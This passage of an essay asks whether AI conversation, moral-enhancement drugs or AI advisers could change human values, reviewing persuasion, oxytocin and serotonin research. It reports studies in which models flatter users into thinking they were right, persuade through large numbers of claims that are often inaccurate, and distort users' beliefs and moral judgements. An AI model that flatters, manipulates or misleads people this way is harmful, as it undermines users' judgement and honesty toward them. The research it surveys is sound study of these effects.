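American opinion on premarital sex moved faster than this between 1968 and 1983, when the share of women with permissive views rose by 30 points. About a third of the adult women in 1983 had come of age since 1968. Even if all of them had been permissive, the total would have reached only about 43 per cent unless some older women had also changed their minds, or at least what they told pollsters. Support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to about 70 per cent, and Dawn Baunach found in 2012 that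 changes of mind accounted for more of the rise up to 2010 than generational replacement did. Adults can change their views on a single prominent practice within a few years, particularly when the people around them are changing too. It is much less clear whether they then judge other things by a different standard.

The longest-lasting effects were in people whom a regime had reached as children. The studies that followed adults through a change were too short to show effects that lasted as long, and the adults usually changed only a habit, an opinion on one subject or their idea of what others approved of. Governments sometimes got the opinions they wanted, but none produced the kind of person Trotsky described.

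Inglehart's theory gives Hassabis some reason for hope because it implies that abundance can change what people want, though mainly in those who grow up with it. If abundance arrived in the late 2030s, the first children born into it would turn 20 around 2060, and older people would outnumber them for decades after that.

Postmaterialists are also not necessarily less selfish than materialists, and their rise did not end conflicts over values. Inglehart and Pippa Norris argued in *Cultural Backlash* (2019) that older and more conservative voters came to feel like strangers in their own countries as postmaterialist values spread, and many turned to authoritarian populists in response.

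## What conversation with AI does to beliefs and values

Mass media such as soap operas and textbooks have shifted habits and opinions while telling everyone the same thing. An AI model can respond to each person's own reasons, in private and for as long as the person wants, so it seems likely that conversation with AI could shift habits and opinions further. Researchers have measured how such conversations affect people's beliefs, political attitudes and donations. The largest experiments did not measure values, so they provide only indirect evidence about values.

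### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known early result concerns conspiracy theories, which have a reputation for resisting argument. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summed up the theory in a sentence, and each participant rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. About 60 per cent of participants then had three rounds of conversation with the model, which had instructions to talk them out of the theory. The rest chatted with it about an unrelated topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

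The conversations lasted about eight minutes on average. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the comparison group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second, which was about a fifth of its starting level. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment two months later, they found no sign that the effect had faded. The effect was much smaller, about six points, among people who said the theory was extremely important to how they saw the world.

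*Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the reduction in belief is still about 20 per cent. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students have reproduced the result in two experiments of their own. The finding therefore looks sound, though the exact figures given earlier come from the original version.

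In *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 participants, the effect persisted through most of the changes researchers made to the conversations. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes experiments on theories that were only days old, about the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The chatbot could counter these too, although it had much less evidence to draw on.

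All these experiments measured factual beliefs. The participants may have wanted all along to believe what was true, just as the woman who opposed the desalination plant cared about the fish before and after she saw the evidence about brine. In the first experiment, however, participants' belief in 15 other popular conspiracy theories also fell by about 3 points out of 100, and most of that drop remained two months later. Perhaps they had begun to hold claims of this kind to a higher standard, which would be closer to a change in values, though a small one.

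Correcting a false belief can reduce hostility that rests on it. When researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue with Americans who believed antisemitic conspiracy theories, those who had initially viewed Jews unfavourably came to view them more favourably. But the conversations in Costello and colleagues' second experiment also made participants more willing to ignore or argue with people who still believed the conspiracy theory they had discussed, so correcting beliefs may also cause conflict, including within families.

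### What makes a model persuasive

Political attitudes are a harder test, because people can disagree about a policy even when both sides have their facts right. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Before and after the conversation, participants gave a score out of 100 for how much they agreed with a position.

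A conversation with a model moved people by about 9 points on average, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. It was 41 to 52 per cent more effective than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade could matter more than its size. In one method, a small open model drafted at least a dozen replies at every turn, and a second model picked the one most likely to change the participant's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, enough to match a much larger version of GPT-4o, so anyone who can run a small model could have a persuasive one.

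The researchers also gave the models different strategies. A model told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing, in which the persuader fits the argument to the listener's own moral values, did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences and listens without judging. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

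The models seem to have changed people's attitudes by changing what they believed about a policy's effects, rather than what they cared about. If the models had been changing values, one would expect appeals to moral values to do at least as well as a list of facts.

Across all the conversations, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, against 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by about 16 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. When they told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, so the errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims than a cause of the persuasion.

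### AI against debaters and canvassers

These experiments compared models with each other, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who were good at persuasion and had strong reasons to try. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations, without being told whether their partner was human. In the first three experiments, the subject was one of ten British policy questions.

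| Human persuaders | Change in attitude they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool. It showed them how far each earlier conversation had shifted the other person's view and what the AI would have written in their place. The coaching made no statistically significant difference to how persuasive they were. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per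 cent of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked with humans.

The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote almost 300 words per reply, nearly instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims changed minds more, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was wrong.

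Some conditions favoured AI. The human persuaders had to type their answers live, without pasting in prepared text. They were also strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or a priest might do better.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants actually gave to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, compared with the average among participants who had chatted about something else. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

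This is the closest any of these experiments came to Hassabis's hope that people will become less selfish, and it is somewhat encouraging. But about four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and asked again. They could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers, so the AI had apparently persuaded people to make a generous choice without making them more generous.

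### How long the changes lasted

| Experiments | What they measured | Effect straight after | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 12 to 17 points | No detectable fading after two months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Attitude to a policy | About 10 points for GPT-4o | 36 to 42 per cent of it left after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Attitude to a policy | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
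| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donation from a £1 bonus | 21 pence | Not detectable after four and a half months |

The reductions in conspiracy beliefs faded least. This may be because people who learn why a piece of evidence is bad rarely have reason to unlearn it, whereas voters keep hearing new arguments about immigration or tax. But the studies used different models, countries and questions, so this is a guess. Human persuaders' effect on attitudes faded at least as completely as AI's, from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

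Most adults' outlook is stable over years, so it isn't surprising that 15 minutes of argument made little lasting difference. This result is weak evidence about people who talk with an AI model every day. If each conversation added the 1.9 points that remained after one, ten would leave a shift of 19 points. The total might be much smaller, because later conversations would repeat the same facts, or larger if people came to trust the model. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions they would like researchers to answer.

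The experiments on policy each asked participants about the policy under discussion. To test whether values change, a researcher could instead have a model argue for the interests of distant strangers, then track for months participants' views on foreign aid, refugees and vaccine patents, and what they donated.

### When both sides have persuaders

In nearly all these conversations, the participant heard only one side. In a real dispute, opponents would have AI models too. If the effects added up, a voter who talked with an AI from each campaign would end up with about the same views she started with. If one campaign had AI and the other had elite debaters, the AI's side would gain between four and five points, but most of that gain would probably disappear within months.

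Older research suggests that hearing both sides of a political argument helps people apply the values they already hold. In 2004 the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault reported experiments in which people heard either one argument about an issue or two opposed ones. Someone might hear that a hate group's rally was a matter of free speech, that it threatened public safety, or both. People who heard only one argument tended to move towards it, while those who heard both were more likely to choose the side that fitted their existing values. If AI persuaders work the same way, a fair contest between them would leave people better able to act on their values, but conflicts between those values would continue much as before.

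The contest may not be fair. People might talk only to models that share their politics, and a government at war could block its enemy's models and leave its citizens with its own. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research showing that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories, so each side might end up with its own false beliefs. They also point out that equal access would give power to the companies that supply the models, because they decide which positions a model will argue for. Two campaigns with the same AI would not be evenly matched if it argued well for one and declined to help the other.

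### Influence through writing assistants

An AI model can also influence people who have not asked for its opinion. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that suggested text and that the researchers had set to favour one answer. According to 500 independent judges, the posts written with the assistant leaned towards that answer. The opinions these participants gave in a survey afterwards leaned the same way.

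That experiment used a model from the GPT-3 generation. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues reported in 2024 that biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's attitudes on other social issues. The slant in these experiments was deliberate, but a commercial assistant could have one that nobody chose, because a model picks up opinions from its training text.

*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with AI suggestions, offers a possible explanation. A suggestion appears while the writer is still working out what to say, so it draws her attention to one way of seeing the subject. She then adapts it, adding her own experiences and tone, and ends up arguing for the AI's framing as if it were her own view. The paper says that the study does not strictly show cause and effect.

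Longer suggestions from writing assistants may influence opinions more than short ones, according to earlier research summarised in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024). The paper distinguishes opinions that respond to new evidence from ingrained biases, which are difficult to change for long. So far, the evidence on writing assistants is about opinions on single issues.

AI may also affect culture. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found that Indian participants who wrote with AI suggestions described their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms. A woman who lets the software describe Diwali as a "vibrant festival of lights" may care about it as much as before, but her grandchildren might care less if they learn about it mainly from such descriptions.

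### Flattery and quarrels

Many people now ask AI models for advice about their relationships, and these models may be sycophantic, tending to agree with users or flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts whose writers the forum's voters had judged to be in the wrong, yet the models told the writers they were not at fault in 51 per cent of cases. The voters could be mistaken, and Cheng and colleagues note that their verdicts probably reflect American norms, but the models' errors, if they were errors, nearly always favoured the person asking.

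The researchers then asked 800 participants to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with an AI model over eight rounds. Half were assigned to a flattering model and half to a non-flattering one. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked with the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and were about half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. The flattering model's answers were also less likely to mention the other person or how things looked to them.

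The version Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* included three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, and its conclusion was the same.

The effect is modest and concerns only what people said they would do. The study also compared two kinds of AI with each other, so it does not show how either affected people compared with using no AI. The flattering model may have made people less willing to make up, or the franker one may have made them more willing. The second possibility would lend Hassabis some support, because it would mean that a well-designed model can help people to make up.

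But the participants preferred the flattering model. They rated its answers about 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Developers who train models on users' ratings, or who need customers to come back, therefore have a reason to make their models flatter people. A company that built a franker model might lose customers to one that didn't. This is a problem for anyone who expects everyday use of AI to make people less selfish.

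Flattery may also make a person harder to live with without changing his values. A man can keep believing that people should apologise when they are wrong while an AI model assures him, quarrel after quarrel, that he was right. If his wife consults a model too, both may return to the quarrel surer of themselves than before. The experiments tested only one party to each quarrel, so they can't show how often both would become more certain.

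### Distorted judgement in real conversations

Experimenters decide what their models will do, so experiments don't show how often people's judgement goes wrong in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. An AI classifier searched for several patterns. One was distortion of the user's beliefs about the world, for example when the model endorsed a conspiracy theory. Another was distortion of the user's value judgements, for example when the model pronounced confidently on a moral question instead of helping the user clarify their own values, told them what they ought to care about, or judged somebody's character too confidently.

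Severe cases turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though they were more common when people talked about their relationships. That rate is reassuring for any one user, but if people held 100 million such conversations a day, one in a thousand would still mean 100,000 severe cases a day. Users also tended to rate riskier conversations more highly, which fits what Cheng and colleagues found about flattery.

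The classifier could only judge what was in the transcript. A user who is told that her sister is toxic may agree, dismiss the idea, or call her sister, and the transcript may not show which. The figures are therefore estimates of how often a conversation created an opportunity for distortion, not of how many people ended up with values they would not otherwise have had.

The criteria are also in tension with Cheng and colleagues' results. A model that tells a user he treated his friend badly and ought to apologise avoids flattering him, but it may also be making a confident moral judgement on his behalf after hearing one side of the story. A model could avoid both faults by asking how the friend would describe what happened. But some users have behaved badly, and a model that only asks questions would never tell them so. These transcripts cannot show how far people should rely on AI for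 moral advice.

### The feedback loop between people and models

So far the influence has run from the model to the user. But developers also train models on what people write, and more and more of what people write draws on AI. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues argue that this could trap a whole population in a mistake. By lock-in they mean that people in general become confident of something false and stop correcting it. The process would go like this:

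1. A model learns from a large body of human writing, including its errors.
2. People ask the model questions and take over some of its answers.
3. They repeat these answers in their own writing and in their messages to the model.
4. Developers train the next model on that material. The model now finds more support for the answers, although nobody has gathered any new evidence.
5. People see that the model and their neighbours agree, treat this as confirmation and become more confident.
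6. Each round leaves fewer people who think otherwise, and so less material from which a later model could learn that the answer was wrong.

Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model combines two main elements, a feedback loop in which the AI repeats people's own opinions back to them and people's excessive trust in the AI. People who knew this was happening would give the AI's agreement little weight.

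Suppose that 60 per cent of a population believe that an industrial chemical is harmless and 40 per cent doubt it. A model trained on what they write gives everyone the majority's answer. With each new version of the model, a tenth of the remaining doubters adopt that answer. Doubters fall to 14 per cent of the population after ten versions and 5 per cent after twenty, whether or not the chemical is harmless.

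The effect of conversation with AI on disagreement depends on how the model presents opposing views. Suppose the population is split 60 to 40 on a question, the model gives each view as often as people hold it, and a tenth of the people who hear the view opposite to their own adopt it. In each round of conversations, 2.4 per cent of the population moves in each direction, so the split stays at 60 to 40. At least in this simple case, a model that reported disagreement accurately would not reduce it.

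The same thing could happen to values. If most writers in the training text assumed that success means a well-paid career, each generation of models might pass that assumption on to people, whose writing would then repeat it. A minority like the abolitionists would struggle to spread its view, because a model that gave the usual answer would seldom mention it. Values could become locked in this way without a dictator or anyone planning it. Some disputes would end, but only because people rarely encountered one of the sides.

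The evidence for the lock-in hypothesis is still thin. Qiu and colleagues ran simulations in which the feedback loop reduced diversity, with the loss visible well before the final lock-in, but this shows only that the mechanism can work under the conditions they chose. They also studied WildChat, a public collection of real people's conversations with OpenAI's models, and found that the range of concepts narrowed around the release of some new model versions, which they describe as partial support for the hypothesis.

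It could have other causes. A new version may attract different users or be better at certain tasks, so that more people ask for the same few things. WildChat also doesn't record what its users believed or valued before they started. If different groups used different models, each trained on its own users' opinions, the loop could make people more alike within each group while driving the groups further apart.

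A better test would survey the same people about their values repeatedly, over years and several generations of models. It would also need a comparison group of people who rarely use AI, and researchers would have to recruit them soon, while such people are still common.

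## Changing moral motivation directly, by drugs, devices or AI advisers

Talking with AI made people more generous in the donation experiment, but apparently not for long. Some philosophers would rather change people's motives directly, through what they call moral enhancement, meaning an intervention intended to improve a person's moral motivation or judgement. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that without it humanity may not survive its own technology.

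### The case for better motives

Savulescu and Persson's argument in *Moral Enhancement* begins with evolution. For most of the past 150,000 years, they write, people lived in groups of about 150 at most, with tools that could affect only their surroundings. People who cared mainly about their family, their friends and the near future did well then. They also came to feel guilty about harm they had personally caused, but much less about help they had failed to give or damage they had done together with many others. People with these same dispositions now have nuclear weapons and are warming the planet.

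Persson and Savulescu add that harming is easier than helping. Any driver could kill several people today by ploughing into a crowd, but most drivers will never get the chance to save as many. The philosopher John Harris answered with the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people in 2009. Persson and Savulescu (2011) replied in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that chances like Schuringa's are very rare, which is surely true.

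The argument for moral enhancement covers two dangers, and better motives would help much more with the second than the first. The first is that a few people may want to kill millions. If one person in a million would release an engineered virus given the means, there are about 8,000 such people worldwide, and a treatment that reformed nine in ten of them would leave 800. Moral enhancement would have to reach almost everyone to remove this danger. The second is a shared failure such as climate change, where even a modest rise in average concern could win votes for a carbon tax.

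Persson and Savulescu doubt that democracy will deal with the second danger on its own. Under the jury theorem, if each of 10,001 voters independently has a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if a bias towards the near future lowers each voter's chance to 49 per cent, the majority is wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Neither figure would hold in an actual election, because voters influence each other, but having many voters does not cancel out a bias that most of them share.

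None of this is a reason to use drugs unless altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis, so that biomedical means could strengthen them. The evidence for that premise is thin. Persson and Savulescu point out that women are on average more altruistic than men, and that identical twins resemble each other in their sense of justice. But parents also bring up girls and boys differently. A biological basis also doesn't guarantee a usable treatment. Height is largely inherited, yet no drug makes adults taller. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, concede that it is too early to tell whether safe and effective methods exist, and claim only that people ought to look for them.

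The philosopher Robert Sparrow also disputes the diagnosis. He argues in *Better Living Through Chemistry* that war and climate change arise mostly from political and economic inequality, and that some societies have dealt with such threats for long periods without altering anybody's brain. Sweden, for example, fought its neighbours for centuries but has not gone to war with any of them since 1814, although Swedes' basic nature did not change. Persson and Savulescu can reply that they want better laws and institutions too. But if institutions can achieve so much with people as they are, the need to change people is less urgent.

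### The God Machine and the freedom to fall

Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, objects that a person who cannot do wrong deserves no credit for doing right, because "there is no virtue in doing what you must." He draws on *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall".

Persson and Savulescu answer that moral enhancement need not make wrongdoing impossible. An honest shopkeeper doesn't seriously consider cheating a blind customer, but few people would call her less free than a shopkeeper who is tempted. They argue that if a treatment made the tempted shopkeeper more like her, he would act for the same reasons she does. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, a reply to Harris, adds that people may already be able to behave well but still need help doing so, because temptation gets in the way.

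In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) tested the objection by imagining an extreme case, a computer that does remove the freedom to fall. The God Machine, as described in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016), monitors everyone's thoughts and can alter them within nanoseconds. It intervenes only when someone is about to decide on a grave wrong such as murder, torture or rape. The person then has a change of heart or forgets the plan, without noticing the intervention. The machine ignores petty theft and tax evasion so that people can still learn from their smaller crimes.

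Most people would never trigger the machine. A woman who has no wish to kill anyone makes the same decisions, for the same reasons, as she would without it, and it is hard to see why she deserves less credit. Persson and Savulescu take this point from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued that people can be responsible for a choice even if something would have stopped them from choosing otherwise. Harris compares the woman to someone who doesn't know she is in a locked room. Persson and Savulescu answer that if she wants to stay anyway, she stays freely.

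The would-be murderer loses a freedom, but Persson and Savulescu think his victims' lives are worth far more, and few people would disagree if that were the only loss. However, they don't count the God Machine as moral enhancement, because it doesn't make him a better person. He may hate his neighbour as much as ever, so the machine contains the conflict, in the sense used for conflicts between states, but doesn't resolve it.

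Sparrow raises a different objection, that people under the God Machine would be unfree even if it never interfered with them. He borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave is still not free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. The God Machine would have the same power over people, since whatever can erase a plan for murder could also erase a plan to vote for the opposition.

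Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the list of forbidden acts. But killing or torturing innocent people without their consent would stay on the list permanently, and if members were about to vote to remove these acts, the machine would change their minds. This would be a form of value lock-in. Almost everybody would want those acts on the list, but they would disagree about what it covers, because people who regard a foetus as an innocent person would expect the machine to prevent abortions. Persson and Savulescu do not expect anyone to build the machine.

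Harris has a more practical objection to drugs that might actually exist. He argues that strong aversions are part of morality as well as prejudice. Someone who felt no anger at a man who had tortured her brother would not be a better person, and Harris doubts that any drug could weaken racial hatred without also weakening that anger. He also thinks prejudice rests largely on false beliefs, which education can correct. Persson and Savulescu agree that education helps, but they cite the killing in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia as evidence of how much hostility can remain despite it.

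### What oxytocin does

The hormone oxytocin helps mothers bond with their babies and couples with each other, and researchers can give it as a nasal spray. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that men who inhaled it entrusted more money to strangers. This made oxytocin the most promising candidate for a drug that makes people morally better.

*Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011), by the psychologist Carsten De Dreu and colleagues, examined who benefits from the extra warmth. Dutch men took either oxytocin or a placebo without knowing which. In one experiment, described in National Geographic's *No love for outsiders*, 66 of them judged how strongly people in photographs would feel various emotions. Men in both groups more readily attributed emotions that seem uniquely human, such as hope and embarrassment, to other Dutch people than to Middle Eastern people, and oxytocin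 widened the gap. Oxytocin also produced a bias in other experiments, where the men decided whether to sacrifice one person to save several. It increased favouritism towards the men's own group and, to a lesser extent, lowered their regard for outsiders.

If that is right, the hormone strengthens the partiality that worries Persson and Savulescu. They acknowledge the problem and conclude that people would also need moral reasoning to extend their concern to those outside their own group.

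But De Dreu's finding belongs to a field with a poor record. Hasse Walum and colleagues calculated in 2016 that the average study of oxytocin spray in healthy people had only about a 16 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose one in ten of the effects researchers look for is real. Of 1,000 such studies, 100 would test for a real effect and 16 would detect it. Of the other 900, about 45 would produce a false positive at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Nearly three-quarters of the positive results would be wrong.

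The finding that oxytocin increases trust has been particularly hard to replicate. When Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale, oxytocin did not increase trust in general, according to the University of Antwerp's *What makes us trust another person*. It may have done so among men who started out distrustful, though the researchers had not predicted this and warned against relying on it. Vogt, Bengart and colleagues then tested this possibility in a preregistered study of 359 distrustful men and found that oxytocin increased trusting behaviour by roughly 15 per cent. This is much better evidence than the field used to produce, but the men were dealing with anonymous partners, not with members of a group they hated.

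Studies disagree about how oxytocin affects hostility between groups. A 2022 review, *Oxytocin has ‘tend-and-defend’ functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates*, concludes that the hormone makes people like their own group more without changing their feelings about other groups. *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack during intergroup conflict in humans* reports that it can help one group attack another. But *The effects of intranasal oxytocin on black participants’ responses to outgroup acceptance* found that it made participants like outsiders more and cooperate with them more after the outsiders had been friendly. Perhaps oxytocin makes people respond more strongly to whatever social signals they are getting, in which case it would be least useful in a war.

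Nina Marsh and colleagues published a more hopeful result in 2017, from a German experiment on donations to refugees. The more xenophobic participants did not give more after receiving oxytocin alone, but they did when they also learned how generous their peers had been. That fits Paluck's finding in Rwanda that people's sense of what others approve of can matter more than their private beliefs.

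### Serotonin and other ways of changing the brain

In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that raises levels of the brain chemical serotonin. They asked, among other things, whether it is right to push a man off a footbridge if his body will stop a trolley about to kill five people. Volunteers on citalopram were less likely to approve of pushing him, and less likely to reject unfair offers in a bargaining game in which a rejection leaves both players with nothing.

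Whether this counts as moral enhancement depends on the answer to the dilemma. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person will say the drug improved the volunteers' judgement, while a utilitarian will say it made them willing to let four more people die. *Normal Human Variation* reports that Harris has repeatedly objected to treating such results as a way to improve morality.

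The drug may not have made the volunteers care more about others. According to a 2013 review, *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, one hypothesis is that serotonin makes people hold back when they expect something unpleasant. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) measured how much money people would give up to prevent painful electric shocks. Citalopram made them willing to pay more to prevent shocks both to a stranger and to themselves. Most people usually mind a stranger's pain more than their own, and levodopa, which raises dopamine, weakened that tendency.

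In 2012 Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues, including Savulescu, gave 36 white volunteers either a placebo or propranolol, a common heart drug. Propranolol reduced racial bias on a reaction-time test but did not change what the volunteers said about other races. Weak electric or magnetic stimulation of the brain can shift moral decisions, but *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* predicts that it will affect only some kinds of decision.

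Persson and Savulescu's most practical example is hormonal treatment that lowers paedophiles' sex drive and so reduces the risk that they will offend. It shows that a drug can prevent serious harm, but the treatment works by weakening a desire, and no comparable single desire causes a border war.

Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine reviewed the available drugs and devices in 2017. They concluded that moral enhancement was not feasible in the near future, because the technologies either had no morally enhancing effects or were harmful. Later studies have improved the evidence about trust, but no drug or device reliably reduces hostility between groups.

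### What faster neuroscience could and could not add

These results come from a young science with imprecise tools. In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He expected the benefits to extend to everyday problems such as a quick temper. If he is right, AI might design compounds that reach particular brain circuits. Researchers now dispute how much of a nasal spray reaches the brain at all. AI might also predict which people will respond to a drug, as distrustful men seem to respond to oxytocin.

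Some of the work would stay slow, because finding out whether treated people are still kinder to outsiders after ten years takes ten years. Choosing which motives to strengthen is a harder problem. Suppose AI produces two safe drugs, one that makes people more merciful and one that makes them more determined to punish injustice. AI could measure exactly what each drug does to a juror, but those measurements would not show which juror is better, and if Berlin was right about mercy and justice, there may be no single answer.

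Persson and Savulescu leave such questions to moral reasoning, and their own reasoning leads them far from common opinion. They favour equal concern for all sentient beings, including animals and future generations, and reject the idea that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Many people would see a drug that helped others live up to this morality as corrupting them. Sparrow argues that any government that ran a moral enhancement programme would be imposing one contested view of goodness on everyone else.

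The people who choose what the drug should change would also have the faults it is meant to cure. Persson and Savulescu call this the bootstrapping problem. They accept that somebody may misuse the technology, but think that doing nothing is riskier and that the process would become safer as people improved. Sparrow, who is less hopeful, points out that an authoritarian government would want its subjects docile, and that a drug for docility is probably easier to make than a drug for virtue. He argues that citizens able to prevent such abuse would probably not need moral enhancement.

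### Advisers that leave the brain alone

AI could also try to improve people's moral judgement by advising them. In 2018 Savulescu and the philosopher Alberto Giubilini proposed an "artificial moral advisor" that would gather facts, consistently apply principles the user had stated, and tell her what they imply. The woman who opposed a desalination plant because its brine might kill fish could learn that the prawns she buys damage the sea more than the plant would.

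This avoids imposing anyone else's morality on her, but it also limits what the adviser can do for peace. A man who values his nation's glory above everything would get advice on how to serve it better. If his enemy had an adviser too, both might become more consistent but stay just as hostile.

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers (2020) worried that a user who only receives verdicts will stop thinking. They proposed a Socratic assistant, which would ask the nationalist what he means by glory, supply facts, point out contradictions and leave the conclusion to him. This approach fits Harris's view that the reliable way to improve people morally is to improve their reasoning. Persson and Savulescu would reply that many people already know what they ought to do but don't do it, and that questioning can't give them the motive they lack.

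Experiments suggest that people follow AI moral advice, and not always for the better. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT gave contradictory answers about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. They showed 767 Americans one answer or the other. Participants' own judgements moved towards the answer they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. About 80 per cent said they would have judged the same way without it.

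Margarita Leib and colleagues (2024) tested behaviour. Participants read advice written by GPT-2 or by other people, then reported the roll of a die, and could earn more by lying. Advice to lie made them less honest, but advice to be honest made little difference. Both experiments used models that are now very old, and neither tested an adviser that knew the user's principles or asked Socratic questions. They do show that people who are willing to take moral advice from a machine won't necessarily become more moral.

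### Why the people who need it would refuse it

Even a treatment that worked would run into a problem of cooperation, because free-riders could exploit the people it made kinder. Persson and Savulescu themselves explain that evolution left people wary of strangers because anyone who was kind to everybody would have been easy to exploit in this way.

Suppose people in a town meet in pairs to do business. If both are honest, each gains 3. A cheat who meets an honest partner gains 5 and leaves the partner with nothing, and two cheats gain 1 each. Suppose also that people who take a certain drug are always honest and everyone else always cheats. If half the town takes it, those who do gain 1.5 per deal on average and those who don't gain 3. If nine in ten take it, the averages are 2.7 and 4.6. Everyone would be better off if the whole town took the drug than if nobody did, but each person gains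 more by not taking it.

In real towns, courts and reputations make cheating less profitable, so honest people mostly get by. States have much less protection from one another, so a government that made its soldiers more compassionate would worry about a rival that had not. A drug that made people readier to accept unfair offers, as citalopram did in the bargaining game, would make them even easier to exploit.

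Treated people could protect themselves by being honest only with each other. In the half-treated town, they would then average 2 per deal and everyone else 1, so people would gain by taking the drug. But treated people would need a reliable way to recognise each other, perhaps an AI system that checked who had taken it. They would also have formed an in-group that reserved its kindness for members, which is the kind of partiality that moral enhancement was meant to overcome.

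The people whose conduct is most dangerous also have the least reason to volunteer, because someone who feels no sympathy for others does not experience this as a lack. Even ordinary people seem reluctant. In a 2008 study by Jason Riis and colleagues, kindness and empathy were among the traits that young people were least willing to enhance with a pill, apparently because they saw these traits as central to who they were.

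Persson and Savulescu once concluded that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, and they still do not rule out imposing it without consent, particularly on children. Compulsion would solve the town's problem if it reached everyone. But a ruler who ordered his subjects to take the drug could avoid taking it himself, and his motives would affect the chance of war far more than theirs would.

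## Whether these claims treat humanity as something that can be remade

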